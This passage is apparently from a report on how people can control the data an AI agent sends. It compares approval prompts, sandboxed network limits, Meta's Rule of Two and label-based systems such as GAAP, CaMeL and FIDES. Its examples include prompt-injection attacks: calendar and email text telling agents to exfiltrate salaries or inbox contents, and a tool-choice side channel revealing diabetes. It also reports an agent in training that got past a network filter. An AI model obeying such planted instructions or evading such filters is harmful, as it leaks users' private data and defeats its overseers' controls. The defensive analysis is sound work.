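A good prompt is of limited use if the person answering it is not in a position to refuse. The AEPD's guide and the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) both list what to check before relying on human supervision. The Assembly, an international forum of data protection authorities, adopted the resolution in September 2025. Both documents address organisations, and the resolution is mainly about decisions that affect other people, such as whom to hire, but their conditions largely apply to approving transfers too. These conditions fall under five headings.

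The first is authority, meaning that the person has the power to change the outcome, as the AEPD asks. The Global Privacy Assembly adds that they should feel able to use that power without fear of repercussions. The Assembly also wants the person's role to be clear. An employee who assumes the IT department has vetted Acme Translate will check only the letter, while the IT department may assume the employee is checking both.

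Competence means being able to evaluate the decision and knowing the system's limits. The Global Privacy Assembly also recommends training on automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. A company can train its reviewers, but someone filing a dental claim at home gets no training. That person does know more than a trained reviewer would about what is sensitive in their own letter, though.

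Pressure from an employer can make an overseer less independent. If a manager counts unfinished tasks, an employee has a reason to click "send". The Global Privacy Assembly therefore advises judging overseers on how carefully they did the job rather than on the outcome of the decision. At home, the pressure is more likely to come from the software, for example when refusing one transfer cancels the entire claim.

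The AEPD says the information given to the approver should include the consequences and risks of the decision and anything else the approver considers necessary, but the Global Privacy Assembly says overseers should see only the personal information relevant to the decision. Approval can still intrude on the user's privacy when the approver is someone else. An IT colleague who approves employees' transfers would have to read the dental letter to judge whether it should be sent, and some employees would mind that more than sending it to a translator.

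As a last condition, the AEPD wants the person to have enough time for each decision, and the Global Privacy Assembly asks for a reasonable workload. The Assembly also accepts that checking every decision is impractical for some systems, and suggests alternatives such as reviewing samples. Sampling works better for finding faults in a hiring system than for controlling transfers, because a reviewer who finds an improper transfer in last week's sample is too late to stop it.

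An organisation can test whether its approvers meet these conditions. The Global Privacy Assembly suggests giving overseers incorrect decisions to see whether they notice. For transfers, this could mean occasionally showing approvers a prompt with the wrong recipient, with the software set to send nothing whatever they answer. For high-impact decisions, the AEPD suggests having two people check.

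These conditions limit how far a record of approval can justify blaming the person who clicked. The AEPD warns of the temptation to blame the supervisor for failures in the wider system, and the Global Privacy Assembly holds that the organisation always remains accountable for the final decision. If a company gives its staff the poor prompt above and a letter goes to the wrong place, the log shows both who pressed "yes" and how little information they had.

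### Which transfers should reach a person

Taken literally, "each transfer" includes every call to a cloud model. Asking the user to approve every call would make the agent nearly useless, and almost all the requests would be the same. In practice, the user has to approve the model's provider once for a whole task or longer, and that approval is a standing rule. Even a strict version of this view therefore requires the user to decide some things in advance.

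Surapani and colleagues propose sorting actions by risk. Low-risk reads go ahead and are logged, a server automatically checks medium-risk operations, and high-consequence actions, including external messages, need fresh approval from the owner. Opening a bank statement is not a low-risk read with a cloud model, so the sorting would have to account for where the model runs.

They also argue that software should refuse some requests before anyone sees an approval prompt. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then send an email. The software blocks both steps because the user gave the agent permission only to read the calendar, and because the request came from untrusted text. It does not need to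 recognise the sentence as an attack. The user can then confirm the refusal, allow the action once or narrow the permission.

Under a pure approval system, a user who carelessly approved a request to email their salary would send it. If the system instead refuses the transfer first and then notifies the user, the salary is not sent even if the user ignores the notice.

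## The view that the agent's reach should be limited in advance

Before the task begins, a person can decide what the agent can read and where it can connect, and software outside the model blocks all other access. This is more drastic than having software refuse certain transfers before asking anyone, but it avoids most of the work of determining which transfers to refuse. For example, if the agent has no connection to a translation service, it cannot send a letter there, whatever the agent or the user decides during the task.

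If a limit set in advance makes a transfer impossible, nobody has to judge whether to allow it. The user has no prompt to read, and the agent does not need to understand why a dental record is private. The limit also works the same way on the five-hundredth request as on the first.

A limit set in advance holds even when the model makes a mistake or someone misleads it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrongly follows one planted instruction in a hundred. An attacker who gets 200 independent tries succeeds at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the model fails only once in a thousand tries, the probability is still about 18%. If the attacker's address is blocked, the data can't be sent there even when the model follows the instruction.

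OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of corporate security, offers three useful terms for this. An agent's reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations open to it. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible once the controls are working. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can produce before something independent has to make another decision. In the dental case, an agent with open web access could send the whole folder to anyone. If it can reach only the insurer, the worst it can do is send the insurer the whole folder, which is still bad, but the user would know who has the bank statement.

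OpenAI's guide also advises limiting both what an agent reads and what it can send, because approving outgoing messages is not enough. In its example, an agent reads sensitive customer records and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply. The approval controls only that message, and the agent, having already read the records, may be able to disclose them by another permitted route.

### The Rule of Two

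The Rule of 2 that the AEPD uses can also help decide which limits an agent needs, and Facebook's owner, Meta, has worked it out in more detail. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session, at least until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

- (A) it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- (B) it can access sensitive systems or private data;
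- (C) it can change something outside itself or communicate externally.

Meta reasons that stealing data through prompt injection requires an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data out. In Meta's example, a spam email tells an email agent to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack fails if the agent never reads the spam, has no private mail to collect, or cannot send to the attacker. When a task needs all three in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a person who approves actions or through another reliable check.

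The table shows Meta's three options for the email agent, with the dental claim added for comparison.

| Properties kept | What the agent gives up | Email agent | Dental claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Sending freely | Reads all mail, but sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | Reads the folder and pages at a fixed set of addresses, but sends only to the insurer or after the user approves |
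| A and C | Private data | Reads and sends mail in a test environment that holds nothing sensitive | Looks up how to file a claim, without access to the folder |
| B and C | Untrusted input | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Reads the folder and the insurer's site, and nothing else |

The dental agent starts with all three properties, and none of the three options fits its task perfectly. The agent needs private data to fill in the policy number. Without untrusted input, it cannot look for a translator, and the user has to decide that the dentist's letter counts as trusted.

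An agent that processes untrusted input and has access to private data cannot browse the web normally if it is also barred from sending data out. A web address can contain data, so an agent can send something just by visiting a page. In Meta's example, a travel assistant can therefore open addresses that come from trusted sources but not addresses that it has constructed itself.

Another option is to split the task. Meta allows an agent to start with web access and no private data, then gain access to private data after permanently losing its ability to communicate. The dental agent could read the insurer's instructions online, go offline, open the folder and fill in a saved form for the user to submit. It has to go offline before opening the folder because an instruction planted on a web page would still be in its context.

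The AEPD's version is stricter in that it also counts automatic actions inside an organisation, such as rewriting the agent's long-term memory or copying sensitive information to another internal store. Meta would let an agent with untrusted input and sensitive data write to a trusted recipient unsupervised, but the AEPD would not. For the dental claim, the AEPD's version is safer, but it requires a prompt before the agent submits the form.

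Both versions are mainly about attackers. Meta says that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, so an agent that satisfies it could still attach the bank statement by accident. The rule also does not mention the call to a cloud model. Taken literally, it would count that call as external communication, so any agent that uses a cloud model would have property C. An attacker normally cannot read what goes to the model's provider, which may be a good reason to leave the call out of a rule about prompt injection. But the rule does not help a user who wants to keep their dental records from the provider.

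### Enforcing the limit at the network

The usual way to limit an agent's reach is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and the network, and to send all its traffic through an outbound gateway. Under a default-deny policy, the gateway blocks any connection that a rule or a person has not allowed.

The chip company NVIDIA publishes software of this kind. OpenShell provides the sandbox and the gateway, and NemoClaw configures them for particular agents. This description relies on NVIDIA's own account rather than an independent test.

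According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, each rule names a destination and can restrict which programs may connect to it. The gateway identifies the program from the operating system's record and hashes its file, so swapping in a different program under the same name does not get around the rule. Permission for one program to reach GitHub, the code-hosting site, therefore does not extend to a script the agent has just written.

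In NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, the user starts a sandbox with no network rules and runs a program that requests one line of text from GitHub. The gateway blocks the request, and the log records the destination, the program and the reason. The user then adds a rule that gives this program read-only access to GitHub. The same request now succeeds, but an attempt to post fails because the gateway inspects each request as well as the connection. The new rule takes effect without a restart.

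A person can also decide about destinations that are not on the list. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes five steps:

1. The agent tries to connect to an unlisted address.
2. OpenShell blocks the connection and logs the attempt.
3. A screen shows the operator the address, the port (a number that usually indicates the type of service) and the program.
4. The operator approves or denies the request.
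5. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the address to the running rules.

With the dental claim, the user would see the translation company's address before the letter went anywhere. But the screen would have no information about the letter, so the user would have to look elsewhere to find out what the agent was trying to send. The approval would also cover later documents sent to the same company, making it a standing rule about an address rather than an approval of one transfer.

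That rule may last longer than people expect. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* said it lasted one session. The security documentation now says that addresses stay approved through restarts, until the user destroys the sandbox and creates a new one.

Organisations can also reduce the number of destinations an agent needs. The AEPD suggests a catalogue of approved services that records how reliable each one is and which tasks it suits. It also notes that an agent answering questions about regulations does not need web access if it has an up-to-date collection of those regulations. Similarly, a translation program installed on the laptop would let the dental agent translate the letter without sending it to anyone.

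### Running the model on the device

An agent that uses a cloud model needs access to that model, so default-deny cannot block the first route by which data leaves. Running the model on the device can close that route. NemoClaw can use Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own machine, and NVIDIA recommends this for sensitive work.

When the model runs on the laptop, opening the bank statement no longer sends it to a provider. Data can still leave through the translation service and the error reports, so the user has to block those separately.

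NVIDIA's *What is the best way to ensure no AI agent data leaves* makes the stronger claim that, for companies, default-deny and internal model hosting together "ensure no unauthorized outbound data transfer can occur". This vendor's claim holds only if "unauthorized" means "to an address not on the list". Uploading the bank statement to the insurer would count as authorised. If the model runs on a company server instead of the employee's laptop, the employee's dental letter still leaves the device, though it stays within the company.

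Reports that software sends to its maker need separate attention. NemoClaw's installer and many of its commands try to send NVIDIA anonymous records of what they did, including the choice of model and network rules, unless the user turns this off. These commands manage the sandbox from outside, so the sandbox's network rules apparently do not cover them. NVIDIA says the agent and other tools may also have their own diagnostic settings.

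A model on the device also has drawbacks. It needs suitable hardware, and models small enough for a laptop are generally less capable than the best cloud models. A weaker model might translate the letter badly or follow a planted instruction more easily, which makes limits on the other routes off the device more important.

### What the limits let through

The most serious weakness is that an allowed destination can receive the wrong data. NVIDIA calls each allowed address a potential path for leaks, since the agent can send documents, passwords or conversation history to any address it can reach. In the shopping tests by Roh and colleagues, agents revealed irrelevant personal facts to sites they had to use, so a list of allowed sites would not have prevented those disclosures.

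An agent restricted to certain network addresses can still send data to many different recipients. NVIDIA notes that its rules for the messaging service Telegram let the agent send messages to any chat. Similarly, a connection to one mail server is enough to email almost anyone. To limit recipients, software has to check the addressee inside the email tool.

Read-only access still lets an agent send data off a device. The agent cannot post or delete things, but its search requests can contain a patient's name and diagnosis.

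Encryption limits what the gateway can check. Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the website, so the gateway has to decrypt a request to inspect it. OpenShell can do this, but for some destinations it checks only the address, port and program, without reading the traffic. NVIDIA skips inspection for one set of software downloads because it would break the connection. Even with inspection on, a typical rule for a website covers only the type of request and the part of the site, so it would not detect a bank statement on page two of an attachment. Decryption also reduces privacy, because whoever runs the gateway, usually the employer in an employee's case, may be able to read the traffic.

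The filter can fail. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in training had got past a network filter, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A limit outside the model is therefore only as reliable as its design and maintenance, although engineers can probably test and repair a filter more easily than a model's judgement.

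Tight limits also remove functions that people want. ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode for people who face advanced threats. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network. OpenAI still holds the user's data, so the mode protects against outside attackers but not against OpenAI itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reported in June 2026 that the mode also removes agent mode and deep research, a tool for longer investigations. A user who turned it on could not, for example, use agent mode to file a dental claim. Even with these limits, OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode prevents every leak, and it names connected apps and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks.

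NemoClaw's Personal setting instead lets every program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on the two ports that websites normally use, without asking again. NVIDIA recommends it only for trusted personal work, but its existence suggests that some users find default-deny too restrictive. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people toward less governed tools. Someone whose agent refuses to translate the letter may paste it into a free translation website, where none of these limits apply.

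### How much command the limits provide

Of the five conditions of command, limits set in advance best meet the condition that the agent cannot widen its own permission. NVIDIA accepts that an agent may change its own configuration inside the sandbox, and tells operators to rely instead on network rules and credential handling, which the agent cannot control. The agent can still gain access to a new destination if it requests one and a hurried operator approves.

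The user can also narrow or withdraw permission, though not very precisely. Removing the insurer's address blocks everything the agent might send there, including a corrected invoice. Some of NVIDIA's permissions are awkward to undo. For example, the user has to create a new sandbox to end the Personal setting.

It is harder to see what data left the device, who received it and why. A gateway's log can show the destination and the program that sent the data, but not the content of traffic the gateway passes on unread. It also contains little information about why the agent made a request. OpenAI recommends combining gateway records with records from the device and the harness, which can link a request to the task behind it.

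Network limits do not help a person decline to use the agent. If a company requires employees to use an agent, installing a gateway gives them no more choice about using it.

Who wrote the list partly determines whether each transfer traces to a person's decision. NemoClaw's default setting allows several sites for downloading software and AI models, in addition to a basic list that includes NVIDIA's own model service. Someone who goes through the setup screens can review these choices, but an unattended installation applies the default without a prompt. Even a list the user wrote covers only where data may go, not which data may go there. The user who allowed the insurer meant to send it the invoice but not the bank statement. To apply that decision, software would need rules that follow the data.

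## The view that people should set rules that software applies to the data

On this view, a person decides which data may go to whom and for what purpose, and software applies that decision to every later transfer. The person can decide in advance, with time to read an insurer's privacy notice, for example, and no agent waiting for an answer. The rule also covers copies of the data, so a ban on sharing a bank statement still applies to its figures after the agent has copied them into another file.

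The argument is most persuasive when an agent works fast. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes an agent that manages an advertising budget. An analyst tells the agent to move money to wherever it earns the most clicks, and within seconds it makes hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. The analyst could not read hundreds of approval prompts in that time. Limits on the budget and the approved targets, set beforehand, let the agent work at full speed.

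### Three ways to decide beforehand

With policy-as-code, a user or administrator writes limits that software can enforce without interpreting anything, such as a maximum spend, the classes of data the agent may read, or how often it may call a service. For the dental claim, the policy could be that documents from the dentist may be sent to the insurer until the end of the year, and documents from the bank may not be sent to anyone. The drawback is that someone has to write the policy as code, which most people don't do.

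With intent-based authorisation, the user does not have to write the rules. The user approves a goal in plain words, and the system turns it into a set of narrow permissions. "File my dental claim" might become permission to read the invoice and the letter and send both to the insurer. South suggests that AI could help translate the goal into permissions, which ordinary software would then enforce, so that the agent stays within them even if it later misreads the request. But the translation can be wrong. If it permits sharing the letter with any service that might help, the software will allow that, and the user will notice only by reading the permissions.

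Risk-based authorisation defers some decisions until the agent acts. Software assesses each request, lets routine ones through, and sends unusual ones to a person through a separate channel, such as their phone. The invoice would go to the insurer without anyone being asked, but the first transfer to a translation company would probably be sent to a person. Someone still has to define "unusual", and a steady leak to a familiar recipient could look routine.

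These methods mostly govern what an agent may do, not what happens to data it has already read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares ordinary access control to a gate that either allows or denies access to a resource. An agent that installs software on a server needs the server's secret key, so access control has to let the agent read it. The user also wants the key to go only to that server. Enforcing that requires software to track the key after the agent has copied it.

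### How information-flow tracking works

Information-flow tracking records which source data went into each result, so that rules on the source also bind the result. It has four steps:

1. When a tool reads an item, the software attaches one or more labels to it, such as "health" or "payment".
2. When the agent makes something new from several items, the result inherits all of their labels.
3. Before a transfer, the software looks up the user's rule for each label on the outgoing data.
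4. The transfer goes ahead only if every one of those rules permits this recipient for this purpose.

Write L(x) for the set of labels on an item x, and P(ℓ) for the pairs of recipient and purpose that the user permits for a label ℓ. If the agent makes y from the items x₁ to xₙ, then

L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ),

and y may go to recipient r for purpose p only if

(r, p) ∈ P(ℓ) for every label ℓ in L(y).

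As labels add up, the permitted transfers can only stay the same or shrink. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) use labels that list who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that combines the two. *APPA* (2026), a later design, also keeps only the recipients that every source allows. The labels used by Costa and colleagues don't cover purposes. Adding purposes would let a user share the letter for a claim but not for a life insurance application. However, the software can check only which task the agent is doing, not what the insurer does with the letter afterwards.

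Suppose the user with the dental claim has set these rules:

| Label | Permitted recipients and purposes |
|---|---|
| Health | The model's provider, to prepare the claim; the insurer, to assess it |
| Payment | The model's provider, to prepare the claim; the insurer, to assess it; the translation service, to translate |
| Bank | Nobody |

The letter has the health label and the invoice has the payment label. The agent writes a summary of both, so the summary has both labels. The summary may go to the insurer, because both rules permit it. It may not go to the translation service, because the health rule does not permit it. The result would be the same if the summary mentioned only the price, or if the agent named the file "invoice notes". The invoice on its own could still go to the translation service, because the payment rule permits it.

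The bank rule also stops the agent from using a cloud model to read the statement. A model on the laptop could read it, but anything the agent then wrote with the statement in its context would have the bank label and could not leave the laptop.

The inheritance rule is this coarse because a language model mixes everything in its context. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes precise tracking of data through a language model as an open challenge. Costa and colleagues therefore give the model's response the labels of everything in its input. *SPA* (2026) does the same when a separate model without tools processes a document, so the agent cannot remove a label by having another model rewrite the document.

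The same rule would help with an office problem that South describes. A finance director lets an agent answer questions in a group chat. Because the agent has the director's access, it may reveal salaries that other members have no right to see. If the agent's answer keeps the salary file's list of permitted readers, the software can check the chat's members against that list and block the message if any of them is not on it.

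Labels can record trust as well as secrecy. In the design by Costa and colleagues, an email from a stranger is untrusted, and the software can refuse any consequential action the agent chose after reading it. If an attack gets past this check, the rules on readers still help, because a deceived agent can send data only to people allowed to read it.

### GAAP, in which the user builds up the rules

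Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) for personal assistants. It runs alongside the agent's harness.

GAAP keeps personal details in a private data store, each under a name such as "date of birth". The agent can see the names but not the values. The user is supposed to write "use my policy number" instead of typing the number, and GAAP asks the user for any detail missing from the store. The model then writes a plan in a small language of tool calls and "if" statements. GAAP's own interpreter runs the plan, fetches the values and labels each one with its name, or with the file's location if it is the contents of a file. The model can therefore have the invoice sent to the insurer without reading it.

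The interpreter intercepts every tool call and determines which outside parties would receive which items. It relies on short annotations for each tool. An annotation might specify that the recipient of an email is the person in the "to" field. Without annotations, GAAP would have to ask the user whether to share everything in the file system with everyone the email server can reach.

A permission in GAAP has three parts: a data item, an outside party, and "allow" or "deny". If a permission already covers the transfer, GAAP applies it without prompting the user. Otherwise it pauses and prompts the user to decide, for instance, whether the contents of a particular file should go to a particular email address. It saves the answer unless the user allows the transfer just once, and the user can revoke a saved permission. The model's provider counts as an outside party, so GAAP would prompt the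 user before a cloud model read the bank statement. However, a permission doesn't specify a purpose, so once the user has allowed the dentist's letter to go to the insurer, the agent can send it there again for any later task.

GAAP also logs each disclosure, because a recipient may send the data back. Suppose the insurer's website returns a confirmation page, and the user asks the agent to forward it to a relative. GAAP labels the page with any data the insurer has received and might have included, such as the policy number, and asks the user about that data before forwarding the page. The log also gives the user a record of disclosures that does not depend on what the agent reports.

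GAAP does not rely on the model, the provider or the user's prompt being trustworthy, but it does rely on the interpreter, the annotations and the user's answers. Stanley and colleagues hope that an open-source community will write and check the annotations. GAAP treats everything sent to an unchecked tool as data that may come back. It covers tools with well-defined interfaces, not coding agents that write their own scripts. It presumably would not cover crash reports either, since they are not tool calls. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so a prompt injection could still make the agent submit the wrong claim, as long as this disclosed nothing without permission.

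### How GAAP performed in tests

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks, ranging from ordering food to filling in part of a company's tax form. They ran seven attacks against every task. In one, a file contains a fake error message with instructions to email a list of the user's files to a stranger. Another uses planted instructions to call one tool if the user has diabetes and a different tool if not, so anyone who can see which tool the agent called learns whether the user has the disease.

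None of the seven attacks succeeded against GAAP. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five succeeded against an agent with a second model judging each call, and five against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes the policy.

In the test where GAAP got a perfect score, the researchers set the permissions in advance where they could and answered the remaining questions themselves. The score is good evidence that the software applies permissions correctly, but it doesn't measure whether ordinary users would grant the right ones.

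The researchers tested how many tasks GAAP could complete on two public benchmarks, assuming that the user approved every disclosure. GAAP did about as well as the unprotected agent on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, but 10% worse on the 60 tasks of AgentDyn, which involve more unexpected turns. Some of the failures happened because GAAP plans ahead. In one, its plan prohibited repeating a checkout, so the purchase failed when the shop required a one-time code and another attempt. Across both benchmarks, running the model cost 2.9 times as much with GAAP, and the average task took 188 seconds instead of 28.

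The researchers also counted how many questions GAAP asked the user over 100 tasks. It averaged 1.5 per task, compared with 3.8 when it did not save earlier answers. One early task produced 57 questions without saved answers and 7 with them. But a language model wrote 80 of the 100 tasks as variations on the other 20, which makes saved answers unusually useful. Someone who rarely repeats a task would probably benefit less.

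### CaMeL and FIDES

Two designs from 2025, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, also track information flow. Unlike GAAP, they are meant to stop prompt injection from steering the agent.

Stanley and colleagues describe CaMeL as a system in which an isolated model writes a program for the whole task at the start, and software checks the program's disclosures against a fixed policy. *Agent libOS* (2026) explains that this helps because the order of steps comes from trusted input, so text read later cannot redirect the agent. For example, an instruction hidden in the dentist's letter would arrive too late to change the program.

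CaMeL's drawback is that it cannot revise its plan after seeing results. It writes the program for the dental claim before it can detect that the letter is in a foreign language. Stanley and colleagues found that CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than GAAP. They ran it with the older GPT-5 because it did much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not run it on AgentDyn, whose creators had reported that CaMeL completed none of the tasks. These comparisons come from a rival system's developers, so they should carry a little less weight, but the AgentDyn result is consistent with CaMeL's inability to revise its plan.

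Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which lets the agent adapt as it goes. When a tool returns data that would add a restrictive label to the conversation, FIDES puts the data in a variable, a named container that the agent can pass on without looking inside. To summarise three emails and post the summary in a chat, the agent fetches the emails into one variable, has an isolated model write the summary into another, and passes that variable to the messaging tool. The agent never reads the emails, so nothing in them can change where it sends the summary. A policy check outside the model can still block the call to the messaging tool.

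Costa and colleagues measured how much this reduces task completion on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and no attacks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

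On a simple average, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks, the agent with strict checks 42%, and FIDES 50%. The researchers counted 152 successful attacks on the unprotected agent and none on either agent with checks. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so part of the drop in completed tasks came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably do better. Another part of the drop is deliberate, since many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is meant to prevent.

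FIDES controls the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools, so its guarantee does not cover the diabetes attack. GAAP covers this attack by labelling every step that depends on a private fact. Costa and colleagues decided against a guarantee this strong because in their system it would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read something private.

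These systems also differ in who makes the rules. According to Stanley and colleagues, developers write the disclosure policies for CaMeL and FIDES in advance, whereas GAAP gets its policies from the user. Users are not in command if the software follows a developer's policy they never saw.

### When labels accumulate

Computer scientists use the term label creep for the buildup of labels that happens when results inherit them automatically and there is no automatic removal. After an agent spends a day reading mail, invoices and bank statements, its memory may have so many labels that almost nothing the agent writes can leave the device.

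Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how sensitive labels spread in systems of 5 to 20 agents. The tasks had up to 20 tool calls, some of which brought in sensitive data, and the study measured the share of calls that brought in or ran under a sensitive label. The share fell as the agents became more densely linked (rank correlation −0.96), because data could pass directly between agents instead of through an intermediary that then kept the label. Adding agents also lowered the share, but if every agent has a link to every other, the number of links to monitor rises from 10 with 5 agents to 190 with 20. Giving sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that does only banking, lowered the share as well.

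Even the best arrangement did not prevent the accumulation. The simulation involved no language model and could not remove labels, so it shows a tendency but cannot predict how much a real assistant would lose. Stanley and colleagues report that none of their own 20 tasks failed for this reason. Their two larger benchmarks cannot resolve the question because the simulated user approved everything. For one person with one laptop, the nearest equivalent to a dedicated agent is probably a new session for each errand, so that Tuesday's bank query does not restrict Wednesday's dental claim.

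Some designs try to drop the labels of text that had no effect on the result. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced the model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer needs fewer labels because the model was given fewer messages. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each piece of labelled text influenced the output, and in one version a language model then decides whether to allow the action. This could unblock many harmless transfers, but it loses the certainty of fixed rules because a model can misjudge influence or harm.

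FIDES can also limit how much an answer reveals by restricting the isolated model to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. The policy can be less strict with such answers than with free text. For the dental claim, the model could read the letter and report only whether the treatment was a filling, a crown or an implant.

Small answers can still be sensitive, and several together can reveal more. A single yes or no can reveal that someone has diabetes. Sixteen such answers can distinguish 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities. That is more than the number of days in a century, so sixteen well-chosen questions can reveal a date of birth. A limit on the total information disclosed would help, but Surapani and colleagues list limits on the combined effect of an agent's permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

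### Releasing labelled data

Suppose the user removes their name, date of birth and policy number from the dentist's letter and wants the rest translated. The shortened letter still has the health label, because the software cannot tell that the remaining text is harmless. Someone has to make an exception, which computer scientists call declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes human authorisation as one way to support such decisions. A system built on rules therefore still needs approval prompts for the hardest cases.

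Defenders of rules can reply that the exceptions may be few and narrow. *Agent libOS* ties a release to one recipient, one exact payload and particular versions of the source documents, and allows it only once. An automatic classifier can block the release or pass the decision on, but it cannot approve the release. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also cites work in which the agent considers labels while planning and so needs fewer approvals. If the letter's label barred it from leaving the laptop, such an agent might translate it there and not need the exception.

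### What the labels miss

Tracking works only if data is labeled correctly to begin with. The most obvious gap is the prompt, where someone might type "file the claim for my implant, and don't let my employer find out". GAAP does not protect private details in the prompt. FIDES by default treats the user's messages as trusted and public, so the mention of the implant would start out unrestricted. Stanley and colleagues suggest that software could remove private details from prompts, or label the whole prompt and ask the user before sharing it. Removing details requires trust in the software that does it, while labeling the whole prompt would probably add a question to almost every task that uses a cloud model.

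A single label can also fail to cover everything in an item. The invoice in the dental claim is labeled as payment data, but a dentist's invoice usually lists the treatment, so it is health data too. Under the rules above, the software would let the agent send it to the translation service. The user could label each line separately, but few people would, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes choosing how finely to label an agent's context as a separate challenge.

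Software can supply some labels. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) suggests inferring them from sources such as the user's email contacts or the access settings on files. *APPA* works with both labelled and unlabelled tools, and sets in advance the most permissive label an automatic classifier may give to unlabelled data. This cap limits the damage from a classifier's mistakes but does not prevent them.

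### Cases nobody foresaw

A person who writes rules in advance has to anticipate what the agent will do, and the user with the dental claim did not foresee that the agent would use a translator. A rule can also cover more than its author intended. If someone allows the insurer to receive "health data" while thinking only of a filling, the rule also allows it to receive a therapist's notes.

One reply is to ask the user only when no rule applies. GAAP works this way, and so does *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, which consults the data's owner only if its rules leave a real decision open. The software would ask the dental user about the translation service but not about the insurer. This seems right, but it gives up part of the original argument, because the user now makes the rule mid-task, in a hurry to finish the claim, and the software saves the answer and applies it again.

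Replacing many approvals with a few rules reduces the expected harm only if people make each decision more carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 transfers, and the user gets 2% of decisions wrong by allowing something they should have refused. If the user approves each transfer separately, the expected number of wrong transfers is 4. If the user instead writes ten rules that each cover 20 transfers, the expected number is still 4 (10 × 0.02 × 20). With rules, there is about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that no transfer is wrong, but a single bad rule produces 20 wrong transfers.

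Expiry dates limit how long a bad rule can do damage. The permission to send data to the insurer could end when the insurer pays the claim, and the user would have to decide again next year. Time limits work less well for fast agents, which can do a lot in a minute. South therefore suggests permissions that expire after a set number of operations. A permission to send three documents to the insurer would cover the dental claim, with one to spare for a correction.

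Expiry dates and narrow exceptions do not help when a new case comes up and the user is asleep or on a plane. The software can only hold the transfer, which delays the claim. Most people could see that a translator who needs the letter for the claim is a more suitable recipient than an advertiser, even though no rule mentions either. Judging that requires a sense of why the patient shared the information, which is the concern of contextual integrity. Labels and permissions do not provide that sense.

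## The view that the agent should judge transfers under supervision

An agent with a good sense of why people share information could decide for itself whether to send a dentist's letter to a translator. The user would not have to answer a prompt or anticipate this case when writing the agent's rules. People would still supervise the agent by checking its work and deciding the most serious cases themselves. They would give it more freedom only as it proved reliable.

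### The case for letting the agent judge

Agents can act too often for people to approve each step, as with the advertising budget. A 2026 commentary on Mondaq, a site for legal and business articles, argues that nobody can really be in the loop of the most complex agents, because people cannot keep up with their speed, the volume of data they handle or their dealings with other agents. It recommends that other machines watch the agent and report to people in a form they can act on, as security software on a laptop already does.

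The commentary regards agents that work in mailboxes and file servers as fairly harmless because people can usually recover from the agents' mistakes, even if they have to make an embarrassing apology. This is reasonable for a deleted file, but not for a bank statement sent to the wrong person, since an apology doesn't undo the disclosure.

Fixed rules handle volume better but miss context. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) argues that no rule written in advance can cover every combination of circumstances an agent will meet. For example, a rule might allow the dentist's letter to go to the insurer without settling whether the agent should first cut a paragraph about the patient's anxiety medication. The insurer may need that paragraph if it explains why the treatment required sedation, but otherwise probably doesn't.

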